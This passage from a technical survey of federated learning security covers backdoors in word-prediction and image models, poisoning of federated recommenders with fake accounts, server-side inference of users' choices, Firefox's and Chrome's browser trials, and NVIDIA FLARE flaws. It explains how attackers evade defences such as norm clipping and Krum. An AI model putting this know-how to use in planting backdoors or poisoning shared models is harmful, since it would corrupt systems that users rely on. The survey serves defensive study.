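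This gives 98.88 per cent for 68 malicious clients and 99.09 per cent for 69, so the attacker needs 69, which is a small correction. The requirement itself is more questionable, because an attacker doesn't need four malicious clients in almost every round. With only ten malicious clients, four or more would still appear together about once every 120 rounds.

A second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack that lasts for five consecutive rounds at 0.001 per cent, which is $0.1^5$. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. Malicious clients under the same attacker can take turns, however. If there are ten of them, the chance that the server picks at least one in a given round is

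$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

The chance that this happens in five given rounds in a row is $0.67^5$, or about 13 per cent. Over 500 rounds, at least one such run is almost certain.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, compared attacks in which a malicious client took part at regular intervals with attacks in which the server picked clients at random. Malicious clients appeared equally often on average in both cases, and the regular schedule was only slightly more effective. The share of malicious clients mattered much more, and the attack became weaker when that share fell below 1 per cent. Random selection therefore seems to protect a system mainly by making attackers rare, rather than by disrupting their timing.

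### What norm clipping stops

Norm clipping, the limit on an update's length that Gboard uses for differential privacy, is an obvious defense against model replacement. In the earlier example, the malicious client reported +10 to move one parameter by 0.10. With a limit of 0.20, it could move the average by at most 0.002 per round. It would need to take part in at least 50 rounds to move the parameter by 0.10, and more if honest clients pushed it back.

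Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits written by 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. One of the 30 clients in every round was malicious, and it knew the clipping limit and trained its update to stay within it. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of normal accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise made a limit of 5 more effective.

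Clipping has been less successful with text than with images. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a clipping limit of 10 cut a backdoor's success rate from 90 to 26 per cent on CIFAR10 photographs. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked about 60 to 70 per cent of the time under the same limit.

One explanation is that clipping limits only the total length of an update. A large change to a few parameters can be no longer than many tiny changes across the whole model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the lists of numbers that represent rare words. Clipping made the backdoor develop more slowly during training, but it ended up nearly as effective as it was without clipping. A tighter limit weakened the backdoor further but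 also made the model worse at its normal task.

The length of the update an attacker needs also depends on the phrase. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 for "pasta from Astoria is delicious", but only 26.7 when they replaced "is" with the less common "tastes". Making the model predict the rare word "palatable" instead of "delicious" took 89.5. An attacker can therefore choose a phrase whose update fits more easily within the clipping limit. When the researchers combined clipping with noise, some backdoors still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. That is a large share, and for five of the ten sentences the required update exceeded the limit of 15. Clipping makes backdoors harder to plant, but a patient attacker with a rare phrase may still succeed.

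### Choosing one update with Krum

A server can also ignore updates that differ greatly from the rest, instead of shrinking large ones. Under *Krum*, a well-known rule of this kind, the server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates in a round are malicious. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $n-f-2$ closest other updates. It then applies only the update with the lowest total.

Suppose seven clients report one parameter each, and $f$ is 2, so the server adds up the distances from each update to its three nearest neighbors. The five honest updates are −0.20, −0.08, +0.06, +0.15 and +0.24. If two malicious clients both report +5.00, each gets a total of 9.61, because the two are close only to each other. Every honest total is below 0.75, so Krum rejects the attack.

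Suppose that both malicious clients report +0.02. Each gets a total of 0 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. The lowest total for an honest update is 0.17, for +0.06, so Krum picks a malicious update. The attacker doesn't have to scale up that update, because Krum doesn't average it with any others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same effect in a round of 1,000 clients. Honest updates were scattered, and an attacker with a tiny share of the clients could submit a backdoored model close to the current global model that Krum was likely to select. They argue that *Multi-Krum*, which averages several chosen updates, is similarly vulnerable.

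Krum also discards most of what honest clients have learned. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and uneven data, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with plain averaging, 86.2 per cent with Multi-Krum and 46.9 per cent with Krum. Krum and Multi-Krum both compare every pair of updates, which would mean about 21 million comparisons for the 6,500 phones in a round of Gboard's British English training.

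Taking the median for each parameter avoids relying on a single client's update, as Krum does. But in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, using the median lowered normal accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent even without an attack. The median also tends to suppress updates from honest users with unusual vocabulary, and a keyboard company wants its model to learn from those users.

### Inspecting updates that the server cannot see

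Krum and the median both require the server to read individual updates, but secure aggregation lets it see only their sum. The sum reveals little about an attack, because after a successful model replacement the new global model is close to the old one and has normal accuracy. An operator who doesn't know the trigger phrase has no obvious way to test for the backdoor.

Gboard's phones clip their own updates, so clipping still works with secure aggregation. However, the server cannot check that a phone has clipped its update, because it cannot measure a masked update. Sun and colleagues suggest *range proofs*, which let a client prove that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it. In 2019, making these proofs efficient enough for federated learning was still an open problem.

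Google's newer system for Gboard avoids this problem because it trains and clips on protected processors instead of on the phone. If the protection works, a malicious phone can no longer submit its own update or skip the clipping. It can still upload poisoned text, but in the 2018 experiments that attack needed 2.5 per cent of the clients, compared with 0.01 per cent when attackers could submit their own updates. The operator cannot read the uploaded text to look for suspicious phrases, so any check for poisoned data would also have to run on the protected processors.

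## Fake accounts and inferred preferences in federated recommenders

A recommender system predicts what people will want to watch, play or buy from their own earlier choices and those of others. In a federated recommender, each user's record of choices stays on their own device. Experiments have shown that an outsider who registers a few fake accounts can still push an item into other people's recommendations, and that the server can often work out which items a user has chosen.

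### Private user vectors and shared item vectors

The model represents each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, the predicted interest of user $u$ in item $i$ is the product of the two vectors:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i = \sum_d u_d\, v_{i,d}$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and Ana's is (0.9, 0.2) and Ben's is (0.3, 0.8). Ana's score for a comedy with the vector (1.0, 0.4) is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.98.

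| Film | Item vector | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular comedy | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Popular thriller | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Obscure film | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The server holds the item vectors and sends them to the clients in each round. Ana's device trains on her viewing history, which changes her own vector and the vectors of some films. It keeps her vector and uploads only the changes to the film vectors. Training also needs examples of films she did not choose, called *negative samples*, so the device picks some at random. Her update therefore includes changes for both the films she watched and the negative samples.

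Few federated recommenders are documented in use outside the laboratory. The conference slides for *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025), an attack on such systems, state that federated recommenders had "no real-world deployment". Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, describe what they believe is among the first live deployments studied over time, a film recommender that 22 participants in six countries used for 53 days. This is much smaller than a typical shop or streaming service. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions Amazon Personalize as a platform where the conditions for its attack could arise, but businesses using that service upload their customers' data to Amazon, so it is not federated learning.

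Researchers ran the attacks below in simulations on public datasets of ratings and purchases. They did not attack the live services of MovieLens, Steam, Yelp or Amazon.

### Promoting an item without knowing anyone's tastes

In Yin and colleagues' PoisonFRS attack, the attacker knows nothing about genuine users or how the server combines updates, and sees only the item vectors that every client receives.

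The attacker first guesses which items are popular. Most items in a large catalogue are unpopular, so the average of all item vectors mostly reflects unpopular ones. The attacker picks the five items whose vectors have the lowest dot product with that average and uses their average as a model of popularity.

In the example, the average of the two popular films' vectors is (0.8, 0.7). If the obscure film had this vector, it would score 0.86 with Ana and 0.80 with Ben, which would put it second for both. The attacker therefore multiplies the vector by ten, which raises the scores to 8.6 and 8.0 and puts the film first for both, although the attacker never saw Ana's or Ben's vector.

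Each fake account reports the difference between this target vector and the item's current vector. It also reports changes to some other items, called fillers, to look more like a genuine user and to stop rival items from overtaking the target item. The printed formula for the fillers has the wrong sign, so it would push them further from the values the attack is supposed to restore. This error probably matters little, because varying the number of fillers from 0 to 199 hardly affected the results.

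A few accounts can move an item because the server averages each item's updates separately. In the Yelp data, 14,575 users each updated an average of 76 of the 25,602 items, so an average item had at most about 43 genuine contributors. Seven fake accounts would be only 0.05 per cent of the users but would supply about 14 per cent of that item's updates. If everyone took part and the genuine users' updates cancelled out, the item's vector would move 78 per cent of the way to the attacker's in ten rounds. Yin and colleagues always promoted the item with the fewest ratings, which probably had even fewer genuine contributors.

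### Results and defences

Yin and colleagues trained for 300 rounds, and the fake accounts joined at round 50. They measured success by the *hit ratio*, the share of genuine users who saw the item in their top five recommendations, excluding those who had already chosen it. Without an attack, the hit ratio was zero. The table shows the results when 0.03 per cent of users were fake.

| Rule for combining updates | Steam (games) | Yelp (businesses) | MovieLens-10M (films) | MovieLens-20M (films) |
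|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 3,753 | 14,575 | 69,878 | 138,493 |
| Approximate number of fakes | 1 | 4 | 21 | 42 |
| Plain averaging | 98% | 72% | 99% | 99% |
| Median | 98% | 71% | 38% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 98% | 72% | 98% | 98% |
| Clipping | 98% | 69% | 19% | 99% |
| Krum | 98% | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| HiCS | 98% | 70% | 38% | 99% |

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. HiCS, a defence designed for recommenders, stores up updates, applies only the largest accumulated changes and clips them. Three of the rules helped considerably on MovieLens-10M, but about 14 more fake accounts raised the hit ratio there to 99 per cent under each. As with backdoors, clipping only slows an attacker whose accounts can return every round.

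The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is weaker. Yin and colleagues plotted genuine and fake updates in two dimensions and found that they overlapped, but a detector that uses all the dimensions might still separate them. Their six rules also don't include a limit on the length of the finished item vector. Such a limit would probably weaken the attack, which worked poorly without the multiplier and reached full strength at a multiplier of about ten.

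The attack also seems to depend on how the model computes its scores. In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reran PoisonFRS on a recommender that feeds the user and item vectors into a small neural network. On the same Steam data, with 0.2 per cent malicious users, the promoted item reached no user's top five, probably because making an item's vector ten times as long no longer makes its score ten times as high. This does not make the model safe, because other attacks succeeded against it.

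### Targeting a chosen group

Spattack promotes an item to one group while keeping it away from everyone else. Yan and colleagues give the example of a supplement seller who wants to reach older people and identifies them by their interest in medicines and walking sticks. The malicious clients invent user vectors for people who chose such items and for people who chose other things. They then adjust the promoted item's vector so that it scores high for the first group and low for the second.

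When 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of users were malicious, the item reached the top five for every targeted user in all three datasets, but for only 4 to 6 per cent of the others. It reached the top ten for 12 to 58 per cent of the others, so the campaign would be much less selective on a service that shows longer lists. The targeted groups may also have been small, since the percentages reported for the various attacks on the Steam group all fit a group of 61 people.

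The median weakened Spattack when there were very few malicious users, especially on the two film datasets. It stopped working once malicious users made up 1 per cent of the total, and it noticeably worsened everyone's recommendations. Bulyan, a stricter method related to Krum, sometimes helped the attacker because its filtering also weakened the few honest updates to an item. Yan and colleagues suggest keeping the median update plus a few close to it, but they do not test this.

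Recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones may be harder to manipulate. *DARTS* (2025) reports that existing promotion attacks had only limited effect on them and proposes a new attack designed to be more effective.

### Why fake accounts are cheap

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large attacks are impractical because of the cost of obtaining phones or breaking into other people's. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to do neither when registration is open, because one device can pose as many users. In a service with a million users, 0.03 per cent is 300 accounts. Using a separate phone for each would cost $7,500 at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone, but a single computer might run them all if the service doesn't tie accounts to devices.

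Fake clients can also take part more often than real ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of the million genuine devices are idle and connected at a given moment, while all 300 fakes are always ready. The fakes then make up 0.6 per cent of the clients available to the server, 20 times their share of all accounts.

Centralised recommenders have the same problem with registration. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack on such a system in which new accounts adapt their behaviour to the recommendations they receive. But the operator of a centralised system does the training, so an attacker can only use a fake account to submit false choices, whereas in a federated system the attacker can also write the model update.

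Yin and colleagues also tested older attacks in which fake accounts train normally on false choices. On Yelp with plain averaging, the most successful of these, Bandwagon, had no effect when 1 per cent of users were fake and reached a hit ratio of 43 per cent when 5 per cent were. PoisonFRS reached 72 per cent with 0.03 per cent fake users. If the operator could force every client to run the genuine training code, an attacker on Yelp would need hundreds of accounts instead of four.

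### Account checks, device attestation and rate limits

| Measure | What it adds | Cost to privacy and access |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, such as a phone number or payment card | Each fake account costs more | Updates become easier to link to a named person, and people without a number or card may be excluded |
| Device attestation | Fakes need genuine devices and find it harder to submit invented updates | The check may reveal identifying details, and it can exclude browsers and modified phones |
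| Limits on registration | An attacker cannot create hundreds of accounts at once from one connection | People who share a university or mobile network address may be blocked together |
| Limits on taking part | Fakes that are always online lose their advantage | The server has to recognise returning clients |

Attestation is probably the most useful of these against PoisonFRS, because it addresses both the number of accounts and the invented updates. Like Google's check for Gboard, it would not stop people who enter false choices on genuine phones. The server has to enforce any limit on how often a client takes part, because a fake client can ignore a timer in the app.

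An online shop could count only updates from verified buyers of an item. That would make fake accounts expensive, but the server would have to know who bought what, which federated learning is supposed to keep on the device.

No one has tested how often these measures stop PoisonFRS. Yin and colleagues began their experiments with the fake accounts already in place, so they tested what the accounts could do but not how many would get past a real registration system.

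### Working out what a user chose

A server can learn more from an update if it knows who owns each account. In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an honest-but-curious server tries to find out which items a user has chosen. It can read individual updates and knows basic training settings, such as the number of negative samples.

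The server can immediately see which item vectors changed, but with four negative samples for every real choice, only one in five of those items is a real choice. To separate them, it relies on the fact that training treats the two kinds differently:

1. The server lists the items that the user's device updated.
2. It labels a random fifth of them as chosen and trains its own copy of the model on these guesses.
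3. It compares the resulting item vectors with those the device sent. A correct label tends to produce a similar vector, so the server keeps the labels for the closest matches.
4. It guesses the remaining labels again, and repeats the process until it has found as many chosen items as it expects.

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on two models, Fed-NCF and Fed-LightGCN, using data on films from MovieLens-100K, games from Steam and phone products from Amazon. Fed-NCF feeds the vectors into a small neural network. Fed-LightGCN first blends each user's vector with those of the items the user chose. They measured the attack's success by F1 score, as Suliman and Leith did for recovered words. It scored from 0.59 to 0.67 on Fed-NCF and from 0.39 to 0.60 on Fed-LightGCN, while random guessing scored about 0.20.

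An Amazon user in this dataset has about eight real choices, which would be mixed with 32 negative samples. Guessing eight items at random would find one or two of the real choices. At the Fed-NCF score of 0.65, the server would pick about eight items, of which about five would be correct. On MovieLens, the attack worked better against people with fewer choices, so revealing less does not necessarily make a user safer.

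### Noise and a limit on shared learning

Yuan and colleagues first tried adding random noise on the device. They call this local differential privacy, but they neither limit the size of the updates nor calculate a formal guarantee.

They then proposed a different defence. Fed-LightGCN leaks less than Fed-NCF, probably because more of its learning takes place in the private user vector. To encourage this in both models, the device adds a penalty to its training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ for changing the shared item vectors:

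$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mu\,\lVert \mathbf{V}_i^t - \mathbf{V}^t \rVert$$

$\mathbf{V}^t$ contains the item vectors from the server, $\mathbf{V}_i^t$ contains user $i$'s trained version, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack's F1 score. The second is the share of users whose top ten recommendations included an item they had chosen that was held back from training. The last column uses the tested penalty that gave the lowest attack score.

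| Model and data | No defence | Noise of 0.1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59, 37% | 0.25, 17% | 0.21, 37% |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67, 66% | 0.22, 22% | 0.21, 60% |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65, 22% | 0.21, 12% | 0.31, 21% |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39, 41% | 0.24, 31% | 0.17, 39% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60, 69% | 0.22, 51% | 0.22, 55% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43, 18% | 0.22, 16% | 0.23, 19% |

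The penalty preserves recommendation quality much better than noise does on Fed-NCF. The advantage is smaller on Fed-LightGCN, where a noise level of 0.01 cut the attack's score on Steam from 0.60 to 0.34 with almost no loss of quality. Yuan and colleagues' claim that their defence reduces the attack to random guessing "in all cases" is too strong, since the lowest score for Fed-NCF on Amazon was 0.31. A stronger penalty doesn't always help, since raising $\mu$ from 0.1 to 1.0 on Amazon with Fed-LightGCN increased the attack's score from 0.23 to 0.33. The main experiments leave open whether a server could do better by including the same penalty in its own trial training.

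### More powerful servers

Later attacks give the server more information. In RAIFLE, a malicious server changes the features of the items it shows to users so that the update reveals more about their choices. It then searches for the choices that would best explain the update. Pham and colleagues report that this is considerably more effective than ordinary gradient inversion, both for recommenders and for systems that learn to rank search results. *Twice the gradient twice the privacy risk in federated learning* (2025) instead combines gradients from several training steps. This attack works best early in training and remains effective when the steps are up to 230 apart, so information from a user's earlier rounds may help a server interpret later ones.

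Secure aggregation would stop Yuan and colleagues' attack, which requires the server to see individual updates. But it makes a recommender's updates much larger. A device that masks only the item vectors it changed still reveals which items they were, so a basic protocol has to send a masked vector for every item in the catalogue. With 64 numbers for each of the 5,970 Amazon products, an update would contain about 382,000 numbers, compared with about 2,600 for the 40 items that an average user would update. Slokom and Bellogin used secure aggregation, clipping and noise with a catalogue of 8,807 titles. For a shop with ten million products and 64 numbers for each, the same approach would require 640 million numbers per update, or about 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

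## Firefox and Chrome: federated methods inside the browser

Mozilla and Google have each run a large browser trial under the name of federated learning, but only Mozilla's trial used it. Firefox browsers trained a shared ranking model, and the main risk came from the messages they sent to the server. The main risk in Google's trial was a label that Chrome gave each participating browser and that websites could read.

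### Ranking suggestions in Firefox

When someone types in Firefox's address bar, the browser suggests pages from their history and bookmarks. *Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions* (Hartmann, Suh et al., 2019) describes how Mozilla trained the ranking of these suggestions in the summer of 2018 on data from a quarter of users of Firefox Beta, the browser's test version.

Firefox ranks pages by *frecency*, a combination of frequency and recency. Each visit gets a recency weight, from 100 for visits in the past four days to 10 for the oldest. Firefox multiplies this by a weight for the type of visit, such as 1.2 for a followed link or 2 for a typed address. A page's score is the average of these products over its last ten visits, multiplied by its total number of visits. Engineers had chosen the weights by intuition, but the experiment trained them, 22 numbers in all, according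 to Florian Hartmann's own account, *Federated Learning for Firefox*.

After each search, the browser compared the score $f(x_i)$ of the page the user picked with the scores of the other suggestions. The loss was

$$E = \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\ f(x_j) + \Delta - f(x_i))$$

which is zero only if the chosen page beat every other page by at least a margin $\Delta$. Suppose someone picks a page they visited once, three weeks ago, over a page they visited once, yesterday, and reached both by following links. The scores are 50 × 1.2 = 60 and 100 × 1.2 = 120. The gradient is +1.2 for the newest recency weight, −1.2 for the three-week one and +50 for the link weight, and the other 19 entries are zero. Training therefore lowers the first and third of these weights and raises the second.

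The browser sent this gradient to Mozilla with statistics, including how many characters the user had typed and how high the chosen page had ranked. Anyone who read the message could tell that the user had preferred an older page to a recent one, but could not identify either page. A Gboard update reveals far more because its entries correspond to words.

Mozilla needed that advantage because it had few other protections. It stored every gradient for later analysis, and Hartmann and colleagues left secure aggregation and differential privacy to future work. Their claim that "no personal data is ever shared with a server" is too strong, since each message described one person's behaviour. The exposure was small, however.

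Mozilla enrolled 723,581 people, of whom 360,518 sent updates or evaluation data. Training involved 186,315 people and took 137 rounds of 30 minutes each, or just under three days. Ten days of evaluation followed. People with the new model typed 3.67 characters before choosing a suggestion, compared with 4.26 in the main control group, though they chose suggestions slightly further down the list.

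Mozilla repeated the experiment in April and May 2019 with 1 per cent of users of the regular version of Firefox 66. According to Mozilla's *Add-On Study* notice (2019), some groups started with every weight set to one to test whether training would still reach the same model. The results would also have indicated how well the system could recover from sabotage, but the notice does not include them.

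### How far one forged update could reach

The server averaged the gradients from each round and passed the result to Rprop, an optimisation method that uses only the sign of each entry. If $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gradient for weight $i$, the server computed

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta_i\, \mathrm{sgn}(\bar{g}_i), \qquad \eta_i \le 3$$

The step $\eta_i$ grew when the sign stayed the same between rounds and shrank when it changed. Mozilla also kept every weight at zero or above and made newer visits count more than older ones. Hartmann and colleagues introduced these limits to keep a failed experiment from ruining the address bar, but the limits also restrict an attacker. Even a gradient of minus one billion could not move a weight by more than three points in a round.

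A single forged gradient could, however, decide which way the weight moved. Suppose 5,000 honest gradients for one weight average +0.2, so their sum is +1,000. Adding a forged gradient of −2,000 makes the sum −1,000, and the weight rises when it should fall. Repeating this in all 137 rounds could raise the weight for recent visits from 100 to at most 511. Hartmann and colleagues describe no limit on individual gradients before averaging and no upper limit on a weight.

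They suggest a variant, meant to save bandwidth and reveal less, in which each browser sends only the signs and the server takes the most common one. This would also give every message a single vote. If 3,000 of the 5,000 honest browsers voted for a fall and 2,000 for a rise, an attacker would need 1,001 forged messages to reverse the result, instead of one. That makes the attack much harder only if one person cannot easily send 1,001 messages.

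### What the server can know about a sender

Firefox sent the updates through Telemetry, Mozilla's ordinary channel for usage statistics. Mozilla's *HTTP Edge Server Specification*, which dates from about the time of the first trial, describes a server that accepts submissions "from any HTTP client" and does not examine their contents. It describes no check on who sent them. The server can discard duplicates by document ID, but the sender supplies the ID. Later processing could reject badly formed messages, but not false data in the correct format.

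A user could therefore forge the gradient, the typing statistics and the number of messages. Mozilla had published nearly all the code, which made the correct format easy to find. Keeping the code secret would have delayed an attacker only briefly, because people can inspect and change any program that runs on their own computer. Publishing it also let outsiders check that the add-on did not send search terms or web addresses.

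There is no evidence that anyone forged updates in either trial, but Mozilla's staff have reported Telemetry traffic they could not explain. In *One Problematic Aurora 51 Client* (chutten, 2017), a Mozilla data engineer found about 100,000 messages in one day under a single client ID, from cities around the world. He guessed that they came from other software with an old copy of Firefox built into it.

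In January 2023 Mozilla began receiving a flood of data deletion requests from Korea, and by late March the volume was five times the number of desktop Firefox clients in the country. Mozilla's *Never Look at the Data* (2023) reports that all the requests came through one internet provider, but from several Firefox versions and many regions. The flood stopped in April, and Mozilla never found out whether one person or many had caused it. It did little harm because the messages only asked for deletions. In a federated round, that many messages would have overwhelmed the honest updates from Korea, even under majority voting.

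Authentication would help, but each method proves something narrower than an operator needs:

- Encryption assures the browser that it has reached Mozilla, but tells Mozilla nothing about the browser.
- A secret key inside the add-on proves nothing, because anyone can copy it from the code.
- A login proves only that the sender has an account, which may be fake.
- Device attestation, as in Gboard, is hard to apply to a browser that people may legitimately modify and compile themselves, and a script could still make thousands of false searches in a genuine copy.

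No method can prove that a person actually wanted the page they clicked on.

Stronger checks on senders can also conflict with privacy. Mozilla's *Using Oblivious HTTP in Firefox on Glean* describes a newer option in which a relay hides the sender's network address from Mozilla. Mozilla could not then limit the number of messages per address, so the relay would have to.

### How Chrome computed cohorts

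Google designed Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, to let advertisers target people by interest without third-party cookies, which advertising companies use to follow people from site to site. Chrome would place each person in a *cohort* of thousands with similar browsing habits, and any website could get the cohort's number from the browser.

The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* sets out the method that Google tested in Chrome versions 89 to 91:

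1. The browser listed the domains its user had visited in the past seven days, counting only sites that used FLoC or loaded advertising.
2. It converted each domain name into a fixed list of random-looking positive and negative numbers.
3. It added up the lists and recorded the sign of each total as one bit.
4. It matched the resulting string of bits to a table of cohorts from Google and read off the cohort number.

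This example uses three numbers per domain and writes 1 for a positive total.

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| news.example | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| garden.example | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| shoes.example | +0.1 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Total | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who visited only the first two sites would get 1, 0, 1. People with similar histories tend to share most of their bits, so they are more likely to share a cohort.

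To build the table, Google counted the bit strings of users who had signed in, chosen to sync their browsing history, and met other conditions. It split these users into two groups by the first bit, then kept splitting each group by the next bit as long as both new groups had at least 2,000 users. This produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by 13 to 20 bits.

No browser trained a model or sent an update in this process. The Chromium Projects page states that "no Federated Learning is used (despite the 'FL' in the name)". WICG's proposal, *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, says only that Google might apply federated methods later.

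### Tracking a person through several weeks of cohorts

One bit of information halves the number of people who fit a description. If all 33,872 cohorts were the same size, a cohort number would provide $\log_2 33{,}872 \approx 15$ bits, the figure the digital rights group EFF gave during the trial. Among 100 million users, about 2,950 would share each cohort. A tracker would need another 11.5 bits to single out one of them, and could get some of those bits from details such as the person's IP address or browser settings.

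It could also wait for more information, since Chrome recalculated the cohort every seven days. If a person's habits never changed, a new week would add nothing, while a completely unrelated cohort would add another 15 bits. The table uses an assumed gain of five bits for each new week.

| Weeks observed | Total bits | Users expected to share the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2,950 |
| 2 | 20 | 92 |
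| 3 | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.09 |

By the fourth week, a sequence of weekly cohort numbers would usually belong to one person. Suppose Ana logs in to a shop under her own name and reads a health forum anonymously. Each site can recognise her from week to week with its own cookie, so both collect the same four cohort numbers. If the sites compare records, the forum learns her name. Cohorts of 2,000 or more do not prevent this, because four large groups may have only one member in common.

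Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson raised this problem in a technical analysis for Mozilla in June 2021. Rescorla warns in the accompanying blog post, excerpted in LWN's *Privacy analysis of FLoC (Mozilla blog)* (2021), that FLoC would restore tracking between sites even in a browser that keeps each site's cookies separate, as Firefox can.

Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, used their own version of FLoC to compute weekly cohorts from a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 devices in the United States. More than half of the devices had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95 per cent did after four. These percentages do not transfer directly to Chrome, which had many more users to tell apart but also many more cohorts. Berke and Calacci argue that their figures underestimate the real risk, partly because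 a tracker could combine cohorts with other details of the browser. They also found no significant risk that cohorts would reveal people's race or income.

### Google's safeguards

Google knew about the tracking risk before the trial. The proposal warns that sites could use a series of cohorts to help re-identify someone, and suggests updating the cohort at different times for different sites so that no two sites see the same sequence. Google did not do this in the trial. In *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's announcement, Xiao (2021) acknowledges that FLoC "creates a new fingerprinting surface" because every site receives the same value. Xiao adds that this surface is far smaller than that of the third-party storage FLoC would replace. The comparison is fair, since a third-party cookie can identify a browser on the first visit.

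The trial's other safeguards dealt mainly with what a single cohort might reveal. Google blocked the 792 cohorts (2.3 per cent) whose members visited pages on sensitive topics more often than was typical. Chrome also withheld the cohort of anyone who was in private browsing mode or had fewer than seven eligible domains in their history. It left out people who had turned off third-party cookies, and websites could opt out of the calculation.

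Google acknowledges in its proposal that the sensitivity filter has limits. People disagree about what is sensitive, and a site that knows someone's email address can record their cohort next to it. The filter also doesn't prevent tracking, because a sequence of four harmless cohorts identifies a person as well as a sequence that includes sensitive ones.

Secure aggregation and authentication, which Mozilla lacked, would not have solved FLoC's problem. They apply to what browsers send to a server, but FLoC was designed to give an honest browser's true cohort to every site that requested it. Fixing this required making the output less informative. Mozilla's published output, by contrast, was 22 weights averaged over thousands of people, which revealed almost nothing about any of them.

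### From FLoC to Topics

Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 in favour of a proposal called Topics. Each week, Chrome chose a few broad interests, such as fitness or travel, from a public list of several hundred. A site could receive at most one topic for each of the past three weeks, and some topics were random. Different sites could receive different topics for the same person, which made it harder for the sites to match their records of that person.

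Topics became generally available in Chrome in 2023, but it never replaced third-party cookies. In April 2025 Google confirmed that it would keep them in Chrome, and in October it announced that it would retire Topics and most of the related advertising technologies. Papers such as *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) recount the programme's history.

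## NVIDIA FLARE: software flaws in the federated platform

NVIDIA FLARE is an open-source platform that organisations use to run federated learning projects together. On 28 April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three security flaws in it, which version 2.7.2 fixes. One let an outsider bypass the access rules of the website that manages a project's members, and another let a participant run its own code on the server. None of the three involves gradients or averaging, but an attacker who controls the server can change the model directly instead of having to get a backdoor through FedAvg.

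### Server, sites, console and dashboard

In a FLARE project, each participating organisation, which NVIDIA calls a *site*, has a client that connects to a server. The data stay at the sites. With FedAvg, the server combines the clients' updates and stores the finished model, according to NVIDIA's *Security FAQ*. Administrators and researchers use a separate program, the FLARE Console, to submit and stop training jobs.

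NVIDIA markets FLARE to organisations that cannot pool their data because of regulation or internal risk rules, so most projects are probably cross-silo. Version 2.7.0 added support for phones and other small devices.

Every server, site and user needs a *startup kit* containing a private key, a certificate that proves the owner's identity, and the project's root certificate, which is used to verify all the others. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* lists mutual TLS as the default, which means the server and client check each other's certificates before they exchange data.

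Someone has to get these kits to the right people. FLARE offers an optional website for this, the dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *NVFLARE Dashboard UI*, the procedure is as follows:

1. A new user signs up with an email address and password, and chooses an organisation and a role.
2. A user who administers an organisation also registers its sites.
3. The project administrator approves or rejects each user and site.
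4. Approved users download their kits. The project administrator can also download the server's.

The dashboard accepts sign-ups from outside the operator's organisation and distributes the project's keys. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, the server can now use port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, so IT departments no longer have to approve a special port. This saves time, but it also removes an opportunity for someone to check what the new service would expose.

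### The dashboard's missing check

CVE-2026-24178 is a flaw in authorisation, the process of deciding what a user may do. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, an attacker with no account could get around the dashboard's rules through a "user-controlled key", a value that the user supplies and the program wrongly trusts. Miggo's *CVE-2026-24178*, an analysis by a security company, reports that the dashboard did not check whether a person requesting a role for their account was entitled to it, so an attacker could become project administrator.

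An attacker with that role could get past the approval step by approving a fake site. They could also change other people's roles and download the server's private key. Each kit has a password, but the dashboard displays it to anyone who clicks the download button.

Banks that exchange keys through a dashboard rely on one website to identify the members, and a fake bank could join with a valid certificate.

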